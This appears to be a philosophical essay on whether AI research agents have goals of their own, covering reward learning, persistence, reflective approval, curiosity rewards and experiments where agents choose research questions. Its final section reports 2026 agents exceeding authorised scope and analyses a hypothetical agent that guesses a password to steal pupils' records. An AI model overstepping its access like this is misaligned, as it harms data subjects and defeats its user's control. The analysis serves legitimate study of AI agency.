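Butlin argues that a history of learning from rewards gives the whole system the goal of getting more reward. He thinks the system keeps that goal after its developers freeze it, because its outputs still result from what it learned. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, generally don't count a frozen policy as an agent by itself. A language model that has only learned to predict text has no goals in Butlin's sense, because its outputs during training never affect what it reads next. Developers now also reward models for completing long tasks with tools, which is much closer to the learning he describes.

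Butlin's account is about having a goal at all, which is less than the sceptic demands. But it makes training part of what gives a system its goals, so the fact that a goal came from training doesn't prove that the goal isn't the system's own. Oddly, the account also implies that if training rewarded the model in the bus-line run for answers that users approved of, its goal is approval, and answering the analyst's question is a means to that.

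### Persistence

Suppose the analyst interrupts the run and types "Forget the buses and summarise library loans." The agent drops the buses at once. A doctoral student might follow the same instruction from her supervisor during the week but keep studying buses at weekends, which would be good evidence that the question had become her own.

Persistence alone doesn't make a goal an agent's own, since a thermostat also keeps its target temperature whatever people say to it. Giving up a goal doesn't show that it was borrowed, either. The reason for giving it up matters more. The student might drop her question about buses because she read a paper that answers it, while the agent drops its goal just because someone with access typed a new instruction.

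The one constant in the agent's behaviour here is its tendency to do what the user asks. If persistence is what makes a goal the agent's own, following instructions is a better candidate than any goal about buses. This is unlikely to satisfy the sceptic, because developers deliberately train models to follow instructions.

### Approval on reflection

In a 1971 paper, the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an addict who wants a drug but also wants that desire not to move him. When he takes the drug, he acts on a desire he regards as alien. A willing addict has the same craving and is glad of it, so the desire is fully his own. Frankfurt used the word "wanton" for someone who has desires but doesn't care which of them moves him to act. By this test, the pianist's ambition is hers if she thinks about it and is glad to have it, whatever her parents intended.

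Dung similarly proposes that a system acts on reasons if it has beliefs, can represent its reasons as reasons, and can approve or reject them after reflecting on them. He assumes this doesn't require consciousness, but acknowledges that the assumption is controversial.

*Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, another paper by Butlin, sets a lower standard. It argues that a system may act for reasons if it uses a model of its surroundings to look ahead and compare the results of its actions. Dung replies that looking ahead only shows that a system can pursue a goal well. A chess program can compare thousands of possible sequences of moves without evaluating whether winning is a worthwhile goal.

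When a research agent writes that it has thought about its topic and stands by it, this is weak evidence that the goal is its own, because models learn from text in which people often say such things. The statement would be stronger evidence if the agent also turned down topics on the same grounds, including topics its user clearly favoured.

Frankfurt's test has a weakness even when applied to people. Someone with complete control over a child's upbringing might instil both a goal and approval of it. Developers are close to that position with a model, since the same training can make it both pursue a goal and endorse that goal when asked.

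### Something at stake

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde set three conditions for agency. An agent must be an individual that distinguishes itself from its surroundings, be an active source of its interactions with them, and regulate those interactions by its own norms. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three. It needs the food to sustain the chemical reactions that keep it in existence, so it can succeed or fail by a standard that nobody else imposed.

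They use other cases to show why each condition matters. Parkinson's tremors come from a person's own body but serve none of that person's norms. A kitten needs warmth, but its mother provides it. With most robots, a designer or observer decides what counts as success.

By this standard, the question about buses belongs to the analyst. If the run fails, the harness stops and the model's numbers don't change, but the analyst loses up to ten dollars and still doesn't know whether to pay for a second bus line.

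Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to have a network of processes that depend on one another, would run down in isolation, and adjust their dealings with the outside in ways that help keep the network going. The agent doesn't have to be alive. Suppose someone built an agent that sold statistical analyses and paid for its own server with the income. If customers stopped buying, the server and the agent would shut down. That agent would come closer to having something at stake, though the company running the server would still do much of what keeps it going, as a cat does for her kitten. The agent could do fairly well on this test but still fail the sceptic's, because a person would have deliberately set up the arrangement.

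The pianist does well on every test except the requirement that nobody else set her goal, which is a good reason to drop that requirement. Dropping it doesn't much strengthen the case that the bus-line agent's goal is its own, because the agent abandons its question on request and loses nothing if it fails.

### Assigned, instrumental and chosen goals

The other premise, that a research agent's goals come from its prompt and training, doesn't distinguish between kinds of goals. In the bus-line run, the analyst gave the agent the goal of answering her question. The agent adopted subgoals, such as matching the schools by their code numbers, because they served that goal. If she had asked only for something useful about buses and schools, the agent would have had to choose a question within the area she assigned.

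The prompt and the training helped cause all of these goals, but people decided the content of only the assigned one. Nobody in the education office had code numbers in mind. Similarly, a teacher who lets her pupils write an essay on any topic causes them to pick topics, but doesn't pick the topics herself. So even someone who insists that an agent's own goal can't be set by anyone else should look separately at what the agent worked out or chose. The strongest candidates for goals of its own would be questions an agent chose with as little guidance as possible.

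### A built-in drive to learn

Rewarding an agent for learning is one way to get it to choose questions without assigning it an area. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, has worked on this idea since 1990 and sets it out in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008). His 1990 version rewarded a program for finding things it predicted badly. Such a program could keep observing random noise forever, because noise is always unpredictable, so he later rewarded improvement in prediction instead.

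Prediction and compression are closely related. A program that can predict most of a record needs to store only the parts it gets wrong, so better predictions let it store the same record in fewer bits. Schmidhuber's curiosity reward is the number of bits that the program saves by learning:

curiosity reward = C(old compressor, history) − C(new compressor, history)

Here C is the number of bits needed to store everything the program has observed so far. Both compressors need to be tested on the same history, because otherwise the reward would depend on how much new data had arrived.

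Suppose the program has a record of whether the morning bus was late on each of 1,000 school days. At first it stores one bit per day, or 1,000 bits. It then discovers that the bus is late every Wednesday and on no other day. If that rule takes 40 bits to write down, the reward is 1,000 − 40 = 960 bits. Reading the record again earns nothing, since there is nothing more to learn from it. A record of 1,000 coin tosses also earns nothing, because no rule makes it shorter. The program therefore does best by looking for patterns it hasn't learned yet but can learn. Schmidhuber uses the same principle to explain why people find some science, music and jokes interesting.

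Whether the resulting interests belong to the program depends partly on what counts as a goal. Schmidhuber's formula doesn't mention buses or market days, so the interest in Wednesdays is a new goal in Dung's sense. In Butlin's sense, the program's goal would be to earn the curiosity reward, and studying Wednesdays would be a means to it. The interest also disappears once the program has learned the pattern, and nothing happens to the program if it never learns it.

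Evolution gave a child her curiosity, but if she becomes fascinated by beetles, that interest is her own. So we can't dismiss the program's interest merely because someone built in the drive behind it. Better reasons to treat the two differently are that the child can later ask whether beetles are worth her time, and that the interest may become part of how she lives.

A drive to learn doesn't ensure good research either. The program would get the same reward for finding a pattern in how clerks number their files as for a useful discovery, if both saved the same number of bits. Developers can add rewards for useful results, but then they again decide part of what the program pursues.

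### Questions chosen by agents

Agents built on language models can also choose research questions without a curiosity reward, if someone instructs them to. Ko Fujimura of Otsuma Women's University tested this in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (29 October 2026). He specified the research area in a sentence or two, let an agent choose the question, and reported every run.

He first did 13 development runs, changing the instructions between them. In the opening run he gave no area at all. The agent listed two ideas, chose a variant of a classical probability problem, and finished in about 12 minutes, although it had three hours. Later runs gave it more direction, and the topics changed dramatically:

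| What Fujimura said about the area | Model | What the candidate questions were about | What the agent studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | GPT-6 Sol | Mathematics (2 of 2) | Shared birthdays when some dates are more common |
| Computer science, for future AI research agents to read | Claude Opus 5.5 | AI behaviour or research practice (16 of 19) | Whether agents check their work less when results support their hypothesis |
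| Computer science, for people in the field to read | GPT-6.1 Sol | Computer systems (11 of 15) | How to rank documents in a search |
| Any field, with a hint about social problems and open data | GPT-6.1 Sol | Social problems (14 of 15) | How to monitor PFAS, a group of industrial chemicals, in drinking water |

In another computer-science run, seven of 15 candidates were about saving storage space or avoiding repeated work. The instructions had limited the agent's own storage and running time, and Fujimura suspects that the agent took its topics from its working conditions. When he later added the hint about social problems, he also told the agent not to choose topics that way.

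He describes these results as observations, not controlled comparisons, because he changed other instructions and sometimes the model. He also never tested removing the field without adding the hint. But a single hint coincided with a shift to social problems in 14 of 15 candidates, so the agents probably didn't have strong preferences about what to study.

The candidates depended partly on the model. Given nearly the same instructions in Japanese, Claude Opus 5.5 based 14 of its 15 candidates on Japanese institutions and data, while GPT-6.1 Sol used none. The difference might reflect a model's preference, or just a different reaction to the language of the prompt.

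Fujimura then held the system fixed and counted five runs with GPT-6.1 Sol. He had planned to exclude the first as a pilot but decided to count it after seeing three later results, which he reports as a departure from his plan. The area was now a new technology applied to a social problem. The agents wrote 77 candidate questions, chose among them and completed all five papers without research advice from a person. One paper compared ways of choosing training points to help a program find small wetlands on a map. Fujimura hadn't chosen that question, and he discarded none of the results.

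His instructions still did much to shape the choice. They gave the agent a step-by-step procedure for producing candidates, told it which faults should rule a candidate out, and had it add up scores for impact, novelty, generality and other qualities. In each run, a second model criticised the five leading candidates, making 21 to 26 comments. These comments changed how the agents measured things but never which question they chose.

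All five agents listed AlphaEarth, a public dataset computed from satellite images, and four used it in their papers. They weren't copying each other, because no run could see another. Fujimura attributes the overlap partly to his requirement for recent technology with public data, which few resources meet. The agents on alphaXiv, which chose their own hypotheses, also kept to familiar material.

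This is good evidence that an agent can choose a specific question within an assigned area. It is weak evidence that the agent's goals are its own, because the topics changed readily with the instructions and the agents judged their candidates by someone else's criteria. The system in the Google and Molecule.one chemistry project may also have chosen a specific question within its assigned area when it selected a reaction.

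### Who posed OpenAI's problems?

OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts may contain many more questions that a model chose. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company said its model had received about 4,000 problems in an internal evaluation, and OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough. OpenAI didn't explain where all the problems came from.

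Several mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the questions itself. They doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of certain ones, which were very specific or went against what experts believed, according to Scientific American, as relayed by the news site Infobae. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this.

The suspicion is reasonable, but the clues are weak. Research papers often end with very specific open questions, and a program could collect thousands of them without inventing any. Results that contradict expert opinion can also come from asking a model to prove or disprove an ordinary conjecture, much as OpenAI's staff had different agents try to prove opposite answers to the Navier–Stokes problem.

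Some questions may also have come up during the work. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that OpenAI grouped the manuscripts into 372 families, which can include consequences of a main result. A model might be assigned one problem and then prove a related result that nobody had asked about.

People certainly chose some of the problems. OpenAI says it set its model to work on the Millennium Prize Problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. The prompts would probably show whether people chose the other problems too, but Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that OpenAI withheld them against the advice of an independent group of mathematicians it had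 consulted.

If the model did write many of the problems and the results hold up, that would be a more impressive example of choosing questions than Fujimura's five papers. But someone at OpenAI would still have asked it for mathematics, and perhaps for problems of a certain kind. To learn whether the model had its own interests, one would have to see whether it returned to the same questions under very different instructions.

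### Subgoals that nobody asked for

In 2026 tests, some agents exceeded their authorised scope while pursuing a task. They had adopted subgoals that nobody asked for, which may look like evidence that they had goals of their own.

Training can produce such subgoals without a separate goal behind them. In the Q-learning example, applying for records became valuable only because it led to a reward later. The same calculation would raise the value of stealing the records if theft led to the reward and training did not penalise it. An agent pursuing only the task its user gave it can therefore do something she would forbid.

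Suppose the education department refuses the bus-line agent access to the pupils' records, and the agent guesses an official's password and copies the file. The analyst never asked for this and would be horrified. But the agent's goal of answering her question is enough to explain the theft, because the file would help it do so. An independent final goal would be something the agent pursued for its own sake, such as collecting private records regardless of its task.

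One break-in is consistent with either explanation, so researchers would need to vary the task. They could put a copy of the pupils' records where the agent is allowed to use it. If the agent uses that copy and leaves the server alone, breaking in was only a way to get the data. They could also give it a task about library loans, for which the records are useless. If it still breaks into the server, using up money and time it needs for that task, a separate goal is a much better explanation.

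Even that result could come from a habit. Developers train some models on computer-security exercises, and such a model might try passwords on any locked server it finds. The researchers could check by telling the agent in advance that the records have moved to another server. An agent that wanted the records would go to the new server, but one acting from habit would probably try the old one anyway.
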